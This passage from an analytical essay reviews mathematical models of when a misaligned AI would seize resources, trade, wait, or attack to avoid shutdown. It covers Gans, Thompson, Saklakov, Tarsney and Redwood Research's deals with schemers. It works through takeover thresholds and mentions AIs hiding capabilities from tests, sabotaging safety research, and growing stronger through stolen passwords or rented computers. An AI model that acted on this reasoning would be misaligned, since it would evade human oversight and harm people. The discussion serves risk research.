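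Theorem 1 concerns what the agent may do. Suppose *b* is an optimal strategy, the agent is indifferent to region *i*, and region *i* contains a cheap lunch *c* compatible with *b*. Then at least one optimal strategy takes a non-null action in region *i*. If *b* takes only null actions there, let *b*′ follow *c* in region *i* and *b* everywhere else. Then *b*′ is feasible and

*V*(*b*′) = *V*(*b*) = max *V*.

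The proof shows only that taking the resources does the agent no harm. The lunch never shrinks the agent's pool of resources, so the agent can act elsewhere exactly as before, and it is indifferent to what happens in region *i*.

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the agent will definitely take them. Let *u* be the best value it can get outside region *i* without any resources from that region. Suppose there is a better plan *b* for the other regions, so that

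*V*(*b*) > *u*,

and suppose a compatible cheap lunch in region *i* would supply the resources that *b* needs. Then, if the agent is indifferent to region *i*, every optimal strategy includes a non-null action there. In other words, the agent takes the resources if it can reach them and has a use for them. Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares a little about region *i*. If the best and worst states of the region differ in value by Δᵢ, the requirement becomes *V*(*b*) > *u* + Δᵢ.

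Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote that readers who already found the informal argument obvious would find the theorems trivial. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad remarked more bluntly that we already knew that machines caring nothing for humanity would treat it badly, just as he cares little for coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. That seems right about the agent's motive, but the compatibility condition is more interesting because it involves the agent's initial resources.

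### A universe of four bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares applied their theorems to a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step, the agent may burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns a 0 or 1 into X and gives the agent a unit of energy. It may also spend a unit of energy to flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, weighted by how much it cares about each region.

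As an illustration with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose there are two regions of two bits each. The agent gives each bit set to 1 a weight of 1 in the valued region and 0 in the ignored region. It starts with no energy.

| Step | What the agent does | Ignored region | Valued region | Energy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Burns an ignored bit | X, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
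| 2 | Burns the other ignored bit and flips a valued bit | X, X | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Flips the other valued bit | X, X | 1, 1 | 0 |

The agent ends with a value of 2. If it left the ignored region alone, it would have to burn one valued bit to get the energy to flip the other, and would end with X, 1 and a value of 1. So *u* = 1, *V*(*b*) = 2, and by Theorem 2 every optimal strategy takes energy from the ignored region. Burning a bit releases energy without requiring any, so the agent can do this even though it starts with none.

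In a variant with one rule changed, the agent must already have a unit of energy before it can burn anything, and it gets this unit back along with the new one. Burning is then a cheap lunch with *P* equal to one unit. The agent has the same goal and the same perfect knowledge of its world as before. But if it has no energy, it can't burn a bit, and it can't flip one either, because flipping also takes energy. Its only feasible strategy is to do nothing forever, for a value of 0.

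With one unit to start, the agent gets everything it wants. It burns an ignored bit, which brings it to two units. It then burns the other ignored bit while flipping a valued bit, which leaves it with two units. Finally, it flips the remaining valued bit and finishes with a value of 2 and one unit left over. If it had used its only unit to flip a valued bit first, it would have scored 1 and been stuck, so an agent with few resources has to build them up before it works on its goal.

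An agent that starts with two units doesn't need the ignored region at all, because it can simply flip both valued bits. Theorem 2 then no longer applies, although by Theorem 1 the agent would lose nothing by burning the ignored bits anyway. So in this small universe, the agent that has to plunder is neither destitute nor rich. (This depends on the goal being one that the agent can finish. An agent with an endless row of valued bits would never have enough.)

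The result also depends on the weight that the agent places on the ignored region. In this example, the agent burns both bits there whenever the weight is below 1. Theorem 3 covers only part of that range. Because Δᵢ is twice the weight, it guarantees that the agent will take something only when the weight is below 0.5. Above 1, the agent instead burns one of the bits in the other region and uses the energy to turn the ignored region into 1, 1. Thorstad pointed out that designers choose these weights and would presumably choose a high one for the region where people live. Protecting the residents this way is easy when everyone wants only 1s. If they had liked their region as it was, at 1, 0, the agent would have spoiled it while trying to improve it, which is closer to what Benson-Tilsen and Soares feared.

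### Perfect knowledge and no opponents

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that assuming a system can find the best strategy means assuming it is "more or less omniscient". Real systems have to rely on approximations and rules of thumb. The model can show what a system with bounded abilities would have reason to do if it worked out how, but not when it would begin to strip a region of resources.

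The model also places the agent outside the world it acts on. Representing the agent being switched off requires a special rule that leaves it with no effective actions in certain states. Other agents exist only as features of a region, and the model assumes that the main agent can already predict their responses. An army defending the ignored region would appear as a large *P*, or as actions that return less than the agent puts in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that they had no good account of similarly powerful agents competing for the same resources.

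The agent may also take as many steps as it likes, and only the final state counts. This is close to the position of Bostrom's wise singleton, with no rivals and no deadline.

Thorstad described a general "wise fool problem" with arguments of this kind, in which agents are wise enough to disempower humanity despite limited starting resources and active opposition, yet too foolish to grasp why they shouldn't. The first half of this complaint is a version of the omnipotence objection, and it is partly fair here because near-omniscience is a very strong assumption. But this is an assumption about capability, and capability alone was not enough, since the agent without a match was as close to omniscient as the others and achieved nothing.

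The same gap appears when Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply the model to the Earth. They argue that it would be hard to show that the biosphere isn't worth stripping. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, roughly 10⁸ joules in plants and other living matter, or about ten days' worth of sunlight. These figures describe how much energy is available but leave out what an agent needs before it can collect any. An early AI system with no solar panels, harvesters or factories can collect none of it.

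Benson-Tilsen and Soares accepted that an agent not much stronger than humanity as a whole might get more from people by trade than by force. Their worst-case warning depends on a superintelligent agent being "somehow able to gain" a decisive strategic advantage, and critics dispute the assumption that it could. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, added that results based on such specific rules about regions and resources can give only limited support to a claim about agents in a wide range of situations.

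### An AI at the bottom of the jungle

The model by Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, does include opponents. The paper, published in *AI & Society* in 2026, borrows a "jungle" economy from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. In that economy, stronger agents can take whatever weaker ones have instead of buying it.

Gans ranked people by strength *s*, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest, and let *f*(*s*) be the resources that people of strength *s* hold. The AI starts with no resources. Gans argued that it would also start with a strength of 0, because its makers built it to make paperclips and gave it no special means of taking or defending resources. To reach strength *s*, the AI must use *c*(*s*) resources, which could go toward anything from cleverer trading to violence. Each further increase in strength takes at least as many resources as the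 last.

An AI of strength *y* can take everything held by people weaker than *y*. Its total takings are

*F*(*y*) = ∫₀ʸ *f*(*s*) d*s*,

and it chooses *y* to make *F*(*y*) − *c*(*y*) as large as possible, because that is what remains for paperclips. Gans assumed that the AI can always use more resources, and explained why this isn't obvious. With today's machines, a paperclip maker has no use for most of what people own. It would first have to spend resources on inventing ways to turn other materials into paperclips, and it would go on doing so until another unit spent on research made only one more unit usable.

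Proposition 2 gives conditions under which the best choice is *y* = 1, meaning that the AI takes everything. Either of these is enough:

- *f*′(*s*) ≤ *c*″(*s*) for every *s*, and *f*(1) > *c*′(1).
- *f*(*s*) > *c*′(*s*) for every *s*.

The condition *f*(*s*) > *c*′(*s*) means that, at every level, a small increase in strength brings in more than it requires. The other pair of conditions is a special case, because if *f*(*s*) − *c*′(*s*) never increases as *s* rises and is positive at the highest level, it is positive at every level.

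Proposition 2 shows where the AI would like to end up. Whether it can get there is a matter of cash flow, because the AI has to rob the weak before it can afford the strength to rob anyone stronger. At each stage, its takings so far must cover the total cost of the next level of strength:

*F*(*y*) > *c*(*y* + d*y*).

When *y* = 0, the takings are zero, so Gans concluded that *c*(0) must also be zero, which means the AI can take from the weakest person for free. (The condition's strict inequality can't hold at *y* = 0, so it is better to read it there as "at least as large as".) He noted that philosophers usually explain how an AI could do this by supposing that it could persuade people to hand things over or trade services for them.

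### Three costs of becoming strong

An example with invented numbers, not Gans's, shows how much depends on the resources needed to gain strength. Let *f*(*s*) = 1. Everyone then holds the same amount, human holdings total 1, and *F*(*y*) = *y*.

| Cost of strength | Strength the AI would choose | Can it pay for each step? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 0.4*s*² | 1 | Yes | It takes everything and has 0.6 left for paperclips |
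| *c* = *s*² | 0.5 | Yes | It stops halfway and has 0.25 left for paperclips |
| *c* = 0.1 + 0.4*s*² | 1 | No, because the first step costs 0.1 | It never starts unless someone gives it 0.1 |

When *c* = 0.4*s*², gaining strength uses 0.8*s* resources per unit of strength, which is always less than the 1 it brings in, so the AI continues to full strength, *s* = 1. When *c* = *s*², the rate is 2*s*, which reaches 1 at *s* = 0.5, and the AI stops there. It could gain enough resources to reach full strength, but doing so would use them all and leave none for making paperclips.

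In Gans's model, an AI that stops at 0.5 has already taken everything from the weaker half of humanity, so its stopping there is little reassurance. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguished agents that seek some power from agents that seek enough to disempower humanity permanently, and complained that proofs about the first kind are often treated as proofs about the second. In Gans's model, the kind of agent the AI becomes depends on where the drawbacks of more strength begin to outweigh the gain.

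With *c* = 0.1 + 0.4*s*², the AI would gain from taking over. If it could borrow against its future takings, it would take everything and have 0.5 left after subtracting what it spends. But an AI that starts with nothing fails because it can't cover the first 0.1. If it starts with that amount, it takes everything, since its takings cover each later step. The fixed 0.1 is therefore only a minor expense for an AI with a modest endowment.

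An endowment of 0.1 is a tenth of everything people own. Nothing in the model requires the start-up cost to be that large, and with *c* = 0.000001 + 0.4*s*², an endowment of a millionth would be enough. The model shows that a fixed cost can block an AI completely, but it can't show whether a real AI faces such a cost or how large it would be.

A fixed cost isn't the only way to get stuck. Suppose the weakest people own almost nothing, so that *f*(*s*) = 2*s*, and strength costs *c* = 0.4*s*. Total holdings are again 1, and *c*(0) = 0, as Gans required. The AI would still like to go all the way, because taking everything would bring in 1 at a cost of 0.4. But its takings at strength *y* are only *y*², which is less than 0.4*y* until *y* reaches 0.4. The early victims aren't worth robbing. The shortfall is greatest at *y* = 0.2, where strength costs 0.08 and the takings are 0.04, so the AI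 needs an endowment of 0.04 to get through. In general, the least it needs in order to reach the top is

*E* = the largest value of *c*(*y*) − *F*(*y*) for *y* between 0 and 1,

or zero if this is negative. That is the start-up cost as a formula. It includes the price of the first step and any later stretch where growth doesn't yet pay for itself. This seems to me the more realistic trap of the two, because the easiest things to take are usually poorly defended for a reason.

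Gans made some assumptions that help the AI a great deal. Using power consumes no resources, so there are no battles that destroy what the two sides are fighting over. People don't build up their strength when they see the AI coming. They also can't form coalitions, so the AI only needs to be stronger than the strongest individual. Davis went to the opposite extreme and assumed that humanity is united.

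The AI is also vulnerable while it is growing. At strength 0.5, it has half the world's resources, but anyone stronger could take them under the rules of the jungle. It survives this stage only if the stronger half of humanity are content with what they already have and see no danger. An AI that grew by robbing people would have trouble staying unnoticed for that long, which may be why the AI hides first in Bostrom's version.

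### Why the AI might not build a stronger helper

So far, the AI has been able to use its resources to make itself stronger. Gans thought that it might instead need help. Gans assumed that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with narrower goals, because specialists improve faster. Gans also assumed that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it.

Under these assumptions, an AI whose goal is not power will never switch on a helper whose goal is power (Proposition 3). The paperclip AI has a strength of 0, so the helper soon becomes stronger and can take whatever the paperclip AI has. The helper spends everything on becoming stronger still and returns nothing. The paperclip AI would make no paperclips with the helper and at least a few without it, so it leaves the helper switched off. Since the AI starts with no resources, those few paperclips must come from trade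 or from unowned materials. The AI would switch on a helper that only researches better ways of making paperclips, because that helper would have no strength and the AI could withhold resources from it.

The AI therefore faces the same control problem with its helper that people face with the AI. Gans inferred that the AI would regulate itself and get its resources through voluntary trade. He considered whether it could avoid the problem by giving the helper the goal of handing over the resources it takes. The helper would then have to switch itself off once it had finished. But it could never be certain that nobody would need it again, so it might keep accumulating power.

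Gans admitted that the result fails for what he called an integrated AI, one that can improve itself directly while keeping its original goals. Proposition 2 then applies again, and the AI may take everything. He said he could not settle in the paper whether such an AI is possible. In a 2018 column, Gans wrote that the optimistic result also fails if AIs can solve the control problem with perfect confidence. He thought a person who deliberately built an AI to acquire power would be the greater risk.

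Requiring perfect confidence seems too strict. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the AI can safely make a million paperclips and a loyal helper would let it make a billion. An AI that wants the most paperclips on average should build the helper if it thinks the chance of loyalty is above 0.1%. As in Shulman's model of when an AI attacks, an AI with little to lose would accept even worse odds, so Proposition 3 constrains a desperate AI less than one that is doing well.

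In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) defended the idea without Gans's assumption about specialist helpers. He argued that an AI changing its own code would face the control problem too. Training often produces goals that differ from the ones the designers specified. In one experiment he cites, researchers rewarded a system for opening chests, and it learned to collect keys, even when it had far more than it could use. Such goals are spread across billions of parameters and are hard to read, so an AI that retrained itself couldn't be sure that its successor would have the same goals.

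Salib thought that AIs would probably learn to see this danger before they learned to improve themselves, and would learn to improve themselves before they could do so safely. They would then have reason to wait. This is a serious answer to the case of the integrated AI, because a single system may not keep the same goals. It is less convincing about ways of becoming stronger without retraining, such as making exact copies. Salib replied that an exact copy would be a competitor, because it would want to bend as much metal as possible itself. That is true if the goal refers to the individual machine, as he expected it usually would. He granted that moving to faster hardware was relatively low-risk for the AI, but thought it might require so much activity, perhaps including a chip factory, that people would notice.

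An AI can rent more existing computers without building a factory. Money, stolen passwords and human helpers can also make it stronger without any change to its code. Self-regulation might therefore slow the growth of an AI's capability but do little to stop it from accumulating resources.

### Start-up costs and near-absolute power

The level an AI needs to start growing, *S*, and the level it needs to defeat humanity, *D*, can be very far apart in these models. In the Bit Universe with the changed rule, *S* is one unit of energy, and there is no *D* because there is nobody to defeat. In Gans's model, *S* is the endowment *E*, and *D* is a strength just above that of the strongest person. All these levels are finite, so the models don't reach their results by assuming unlimited power.

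Neither model shows that an AI with few resources would succeed. Benson-Tilsen and Soares gave their agent near-perfect knowledge, and Gans gave his agent divided and passive opponents. Even with these advantages, an AI makes no progress if it lacks the resources it needs to start. The objection that an AI would begin without money or machines is therefore stronger than the objection that it would have to be nearly omnipotent, but it holds only if the AI needs more to start than its makers, customers and victims would supply.

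Tarsney's paper also gives the critics a point about motive. He measured an agent's power by which outcomes it could bring about and with what probabilities. Any agent that maximises expected value would welcome absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because it could then choose its favourite. Lesser amounts of power are harder to compare. An agent that likes most outcomes will mainly want the power to prevent a few disasters, while one that dislikes most outcomes will want the power to secure its few favourites. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions by power can always predict which one an agent is more likely to choose unless something is known about the agent's goals.

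He concluded that instrumental convergence predicts more about an AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than about one with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and means giving up other good options. This supports a weaker form of the omnipotence objection, because the argument that almost any goal would lead an AI to seek control is most reliable when the AI could become nearly omnipotent.

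## Mathematical models of when an AI would take instead of trade or wait

An AI that could seize resources might still do better by trading for them, or by waiting until it was stronger. Benson-Tilsen and Soares granted this in passing for an agent not much stronger than humanity. Several recent models cover this choice in detail, and the result of one is fairly reassuring even for an AI that nobody can resist. This is a different challenge from Davis's doubt that intelligence would bring so much power, because the models concern what an AI would do with whatever power it had.

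### Zinc, theft and punishment

In the most optimistic model, from *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025), a superintelligence wants paperclips and gives human welfare no weight. It needs zinc, which people own, and it can either buy the zinc at the market price or steal it. If it steals, people can either let the theft go or spend resources to punish it.

Trade is worth *E* to the AI and unpunished theft is worth *S*. If people punish the theft, they take the zinc back and the AI suffers a loss of *P*, perhaps through fines, limits on its electricity and computing, or the loss of its internet access. Thompson assumed that

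*S* > *E* > −*P*.

People lose *H* if they ignore the theft and *C* if they punish it, so a threat to punish is credible only if *C* < *H*. If the AI foresees a credible sanction, it trades, because *E* is better than −*P*. If people would lose more by punishing the theft than by ignoring it, they won't punish, so the AI steals.

Thompson pointed out that people would rationally tolerate some thefts, as societies tolerate some crime. But an AI that uses what it steals to grow stronger could commit a long series of thefts, each too small to be worth punishing, until it was strong enough to resist punishment. A game with a single theft can't represent this.

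### Rivals, taxes and payment in advance

Thompson then removed the threat of punishment and looked for other reasons for restraint. In one version, several equally strong AIs each control a territory. The local AI can steal everything, which brings in *S* once. People then move part of their zinc production to a rival that takes less, and the local AI gets only *s* in each later period. Or it can skim a moderate amount, *T*, in every period, which is little enough that people stay. If the AI values the next period at a fraction *δ* of the present one, it prefers to skim when

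*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

With invented values of *S* = 10, *T* = 4 and *s* = 2, the AI skims if *δ* is at least 0.75.

The same inequality also applies to an AI with no rivals, but for a different reason. People who have lost everything have little incentive to produce more zinc, so a patient monopolist taxes them instead of ruining them. Thompson took this idea from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats. He expected a superintelligence to be very patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He also accepted that the logic extends to slavery, where the AI would give its slaves food, medical care and education as far as this raised their output.

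In the last version, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People produce just enough zinc for themselves, so that there is almost nothing to steal, and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance. If ignoring people is worth *I* to the AI, and it values later delivery at a fraction *β* of immediate delivery, the AI pays when *β* ≥ *I*/*E*. Thompson adapted this version from Peter Leeson's study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

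He concluded that the worst outcome requires three conditions to hold at once:

1. People cannot credibly punish the AI.
2. They have no rival AI to flee to.
3. The AI is short-sighted.

### Whether people stay worth keeping

The inequality also depends on Thompson's assumption that *T* is greater than *s*, meaning that the AI earns more by taxing people than it would earn after robbing them. If the AI instead used what it had stolen to build automated mines, *s* might rise from 2 to 5. To satisfy the inequality, *δ* would then have to be at least 1.2, but it can't exceed 1, so the AI would steal however patient it was. Patience may even make theft more likely, because a patient AI is more willing to spend years building the mines.

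Thompson's zinc is also something people produce. Refusing to work protects goods that don't exist yet, and fleeing protects goods people can make elsewhere. The original paperclip argument is largely about land, sunlight, ore and power stations, which already exist, and refugees can't carry most of them away.

Thompson's answer, given in a footnote, is comparative advantage. Even if a superintelligence were better than people at making zinc, its computing power might be worth more designing nanomachines, in which case it would leave the zinc to them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, replied that comparative advantage shows only that people add something to the AI's output, and that to be worth keeping they must add more than they use up.

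In Mohseni's bargaining model, *θ* is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people. Let *x* be the share of all resources that people need in order to keep working and to be at least as well off as they were before AI. An AI that doesn't care about people gains from leaving them this much only if

1 − *θ* > *x*.

Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands. On Mohseni's formula for human welfare, people then need 10% of all resources to live as well as before. If the AI could manage 95% of its output alone, human cooperation is worth only 5% to it, which is less than people need, so the bargain fails. If resources became a hundred times as productive, people would need only 1%, and the bargain could succeed. Economic growth therefore helps people as long as their needs shrink faster than their usefulness to the AI, although they will always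 need some land, food and energy.

Rivalry between AIs doesn't remove this limit. According to Mohseni, AIs that compete for human partners can bid the human share up to 1 − *θ* but no higher. Competition among people lowers the share, because an AI that can hire any of several similar groups has no reason to pay any of them well. Mohseni's example is US horses and mules, most of which disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work.

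Thompson has a partial defence. Mohseni measured success against life before AI, so people could fall short of that standard and still be alive and paying taxes. Mohseni also assumed, without showing, that more capable AIs would become more independent of people. If an AI could get everything it wanted without affecting what people have, people would be no worse off when trade ended. Thompson suggested that people could pay a self-sufficient AI to limit its pollution or other damage. But such an AI would want little from people except the resources they hold, which it could take.

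Trade therefore protects people best while an AI still depends on their factories and power stations, which is also when people can most easily punish it.

### When punishment might fail

In Thompson's first game, punishment always works once people decide to use it. A real AI might hide the theft or fight off the response. Let *q* be the chance that a theft succeeds. (*S* is still the value of the theft here, and not the level of resources an AI needs to start growing.) Theft pays on average when *qS* − (1 − *q*)*P* > *E*, which means

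*q* > (*E* + *P*)/(*S* + *P*).

This is Shulman's condition for when an AI attacks, rewritten with Thompson's payoffs. Some invented numbers show how far the threshold can move:

| The AI's situation | *E* | *S* | *P* | Theft pays if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade is useful and the prize is modest | 1 | 10 | 20 | 70% |
| The prize is enormous | 1 | 1,000 | 20 | About 2% |
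| The AI expects its owners to replace it | −10 | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Replacement is as bad as punishment | −20 | 10 | 20 | 0% |

The AI is equally powerful in every row. If it attacks with a 2% chance of success, it will nearly always lose, but it might do serious harm in the attempt, and people would then know it was dangerous. An AI that requires a 70% chance of success waits until it will probably win.

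The bottom row may be the most realistic for today's arrangements. The main ways to punish a program are to shut it down or retrain it. Companies do both to obedient models when a better one is ready, so the threat of either gives a model little reason to obey.

If the formula's numbers measure how much the AI values each outcome, they already reflect its attitude to risk. But if *S* rises from 10 to 1,000 only because the AI would get a hundred times as many resources, the calculation assumes that the AI values each extra unit as much as the last. Most people don't value money that way, and an AI might not value resources that way either.

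*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AIs to value extra resources less and less. It recommends approximating the utility function

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−*αw*),

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars and a higher *α* means more caution. Suppose *α* is 0.01, the AI gives a takeover a 50% chance of success, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that people would honour a promised payment. A payment of about $394 is then enough to make it cooperate. An AI indifferent to risk would demand more than half of all the resources in the universe, even if it trusted the promise completely. With an *α* ten thousand times smaller, the price rises to about $3.94 million, which a rich company could afford.

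The size of the prize hardly matters to such an AI, because its utility can never exceed 1. It compares the chance of being paid with the chance of winning. This removes the 2% threshold in the table, but it offers no protection against an AI that is almost certain to win, since no promise of payment could be more reliable. Too much risk aversion also backfires, because an extremely risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with near certainty than take a 51% chance of $394. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* points out that developers can train AIs only on low-stakes gambles, while safety depends on how they choose when the stakes are astronomically high.

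### Patience and waiting

Thompson's AI spares people because it is patient. In Saklakov (2026), *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, patience makes an AI attack. Saklakov's AI earns a reward of *r* at every step, but people may shut it down with probability *p* per step. It can pay a one-time cost *C* to seize control, after which nobody can ever shut it down. If it values the next step at a fraction *γ* of the present one, it seizes control when

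−*C* + *γr*/(1 − *γ*) > *r*/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)).

When *C* is zero, this reduces to *γ* > 1/(1 + √*p*). With a 1% risk of shutdown per step, any *γ* above about 0.91 is enough. At *γ* = 0.99, the AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to end the threat.

The two results are compatible because a patient AI protects its future income in both models. In Thompson's model, robbing people destroys that income, whereas in Saklakov's, people might cut it off. Patience therefore helps people only if the AI expects to do well for a long time under their control.

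Saklakov assumed that an attempt to seize control always succeeds, which is close to what Davis called virtual omnipotence. The result depends heavily on this assumption. With *γ* = 0.99 and *p* = 1%, attacking looks like the obvious choice for the AI if success is certain. But if failure is possible and means shutdown, the AI needs a chance of success above about 51%, even when the attempt has no other downside, so attacking at even odds would be a mistake.

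The model also leaves out the main reason for waiting, which, as Saklakov acknowledged in a footnote, is that the AI might become stronger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI has a 20% chance of success today and would have a 60% chance in a year. If success is all it cares about, it should wait as long as it has more than a one in three chance of still being in operation by then. In general, it waits when

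chance of surviving until later × later chance of success > present chance of success.

When developers replace models often, an AI has less reason to wait, which could lead it either to attack while it is weak or to give up. Leaving one model in place for years, with growing access to money and computers, gives it more reason to wait.

An AI that is waiting behaves much like one that is content to trade, so good behaviour from an AI with poor odds is weak evidence of how it would behave with better ones. Capability tests may not resolve this uncertainty either. Mohseni showed that if people would halt any highly capable AI, and an AI loses little by hiding its ability, then every capable AI has a reason to hide it, including a well-meaning one that values continuing its work. In the same model, people stop development if they expect the next bargain to leave them worse off than today's,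 even when both sides could gain from continuing, because the AI cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger.

### Deals with AIs that expect to be replaced

One response is to give an early AI something to lose. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* is about AIs that secretly work against their developers but have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. In the table, an AI that expects replacement needs a 33% chance of success to justify a takeover attempt, so an AI this weak shouldn't make one. It could still sabotage safety research or leave security holes for a successor to use.

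The AI is unlikely to gain much from helping a successor, though, because the successor may have different goals, may not help in return, and may be as hard for the AI to align as the AI was for its developers. People can offer a better deal. In Redwood Research's main example, a company donates money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI reveals that it is misaligned, stops its sabotage and reports any security flaws it knows of. Most of the money stays in escrow until people have better tools for checking whether the AI kept the agreement.

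If such a deal raised *E* from −10 to 5, the threshold in the table would rise from 33% to 83%. That would be a large gain in safety without changing the AI's ultimate goals or its power, but only if the AI believed the offer. It would have reason to doubt it, because an AI has no legal standing to enforce a contract and knows that developers sometimes train models on invented facts.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a deal must offer both sides enough as well as be credible, and that a laboratory in California has no authority to promise away part of humanity's future. The window for a deal might also be short, because fast progress could take an AI almost directly from being so well controlled that nobody needs a deal to being so powerful that $100 billion wouldn't satisfy it. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*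 recommends offering AIs alternatives to working for people as well as compensation. All these proposals depend on the AI being far from omnipotent, because an AI that could take what it wanted would have no use for them.

### Tarsney on near-absolute power

The models so far specify what the AI wants, but Tarsney asked what one can predict about an agent without knowing its goals. He placed the agent in a decision tree whose branches depend on its choices or on chance. Each position in the tree gives the agent a set of lotteries to choose from, where a lottery is a list of final outcomes with their probabilities. Roughly, an agent with more power has a larger set of lotteries.

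To represent ignorance about goals, Tarsney supposed that the agent's utility function is random. The random process favours no outcome over another, rules out no pattern of preferences, and has no chance of producing an agent that is indifferent to everything. He then compared four meanings of "larger":

| A position gives more power if | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery the other does, and more | More likely to pick it than the other |
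| It extends the other's lotteries in every direction | Almost certain to pick it |
| It offers every lottery the other does, and more, after relabelling the outcomes | At least as likely to pick it |
| It extends the other's lotteries in every direction after relabelling | More likely to pick it than the other |

The top row supports the familiar claim about survival. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, and a surviving agent could usually get that same lottery by doing nothing. More money or energy might improve an agent's chances whatever it wanted, which would satisfy the second row. Tarsney admitted that this involves much idealisation.

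Real choices usually close off some options while opening others, and then none of the four definitions may apply. With four possible outcomes, one position might let the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another might let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers the first position, because it is certain to succeed there and has only a 5/6 chance in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second position, which raises its chance from 1/3 to 1/2. Predicting which position a random agent will probably choose therefore requires knowing which kind of agent is more common.

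Absolute power removes this difficulty because it makes every possible lottery available. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a position's value changes smoothly with the lotteries it offers.

Suppose the agent's best outcome is worth 1 and its worst 0, so that absolute power is worth 1 to it whatever its goals are. If its present prospects are worth *u* and a failed attempt is worth *f*, it should seek absolute power when its chance of success is above the earlier threshold, which is now (*u* − *f*)/(1 − *f*). With *f* = 0, an agent whose prospects are worth 0.2 should try if its chance of success is above 20%, while one whose prospects are worth 0.9 needs a chance above 90%. For a smaller amount of power, the 1 in the formula must be replaced by a value that depends on the agent's goals, so the threshold no longer gives a general prediction.

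This gives only limited support to critics such as Davis. Instrumental convergence predicts little about an AI with many strong rivals, but that doesn't mean such an AI would be restrained. Tarsney remarked that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. His finding also concerns the power an AI could gain over time. An AI with very little power today might still have a good chance of eventually gaining near-absolute power, and it would then be tempted to seek power from the start.

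Seeking power doesn't necessarily mean taking it from people. Tarsney imagined a group of friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would go along with anyone else's choice of toppings, so that they all have absolute power over the order at once. Agents compete for power only when they want different things and won't defer to one another, which is the situation most arguments about resource-seeking AI describe.

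### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

Thorstad argued that discussions of instrumental convergence run three claims together:

- **Goal realisation**: power would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
- **Goal pursuit**: a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit**: a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

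Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, and he pursues it to the extent of hoping for a monthly salary. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe must show that an AI would pursue resources even when doing so seriously harms people, not only that resources would be useful to it or that it would pursue them to some degree.

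The distinction seems right, and the threshold formula helps show when it matters. Suppose an AI's dislike of harming people lowers the value of a successful theft by 8. With the modest prize, *S* falls from 10 to 2 and the threshold rises from 70% to about 95%. With the enormous prize, *S* falls from 1,000 to 992 and the threshold stays at about 2%. A fixed dislike of harming people therefore protects them only when the prize is small. Thorstad used the term "rapid swamping" for the possibility that an agent could gain so much of what it wants that the gain outweighs its concern about disempowering humanity. He thought supporters of the argument had given too little reason to expect this.

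His evidence that AIs will have adequate scruples is thin, however. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but not how a more capable system would act if it had the means. A system that was waiting for better odds would also refuse.

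Thorstad made a stronger argument against a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), which Saklakov used to argue that almost any misaligned AI would resist shutdown. In the theorem, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. Most ways of assigning rewards to states favour keeping more options open, and therefore avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting implies that most agents would choose to go there. Either the danger is very easy to avoid, or counting possible rewards is a poor guide to what a trained AI will want. The second seems much more plausible. This objection doesn't affect Thompson's or Mohseni's models, which start from the AI's payoffs and don't count possible goals.

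Supporters of the argument can also reply that a single sufficiently powerful agent seeking total control would be enough to cause catastrophe, and that competition might favour such agents. In Mohseni's model of a population of AIs, each variant spreads in proportion to the resources it keeps. Aligned variants leave a share for people, while misaligned ones leave nothing. The misaligned variants gain ground unless their expected loss from punishment is at least as large as the share the aligned ones give up. If aligned AIs leave people 10%, for instance, and monitors catch a fifth of the misaligned ones and confiscate 40% of their resources, the expected loss is only 8%, so the misaligned variants spread. But this result depends on AIs multiplying according to what they keep. As long as developers and customers decide which models to copy, they may be quickest to retire an AI that takes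 too much.

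## Estimates of the computers, money and physical industry an AI would need

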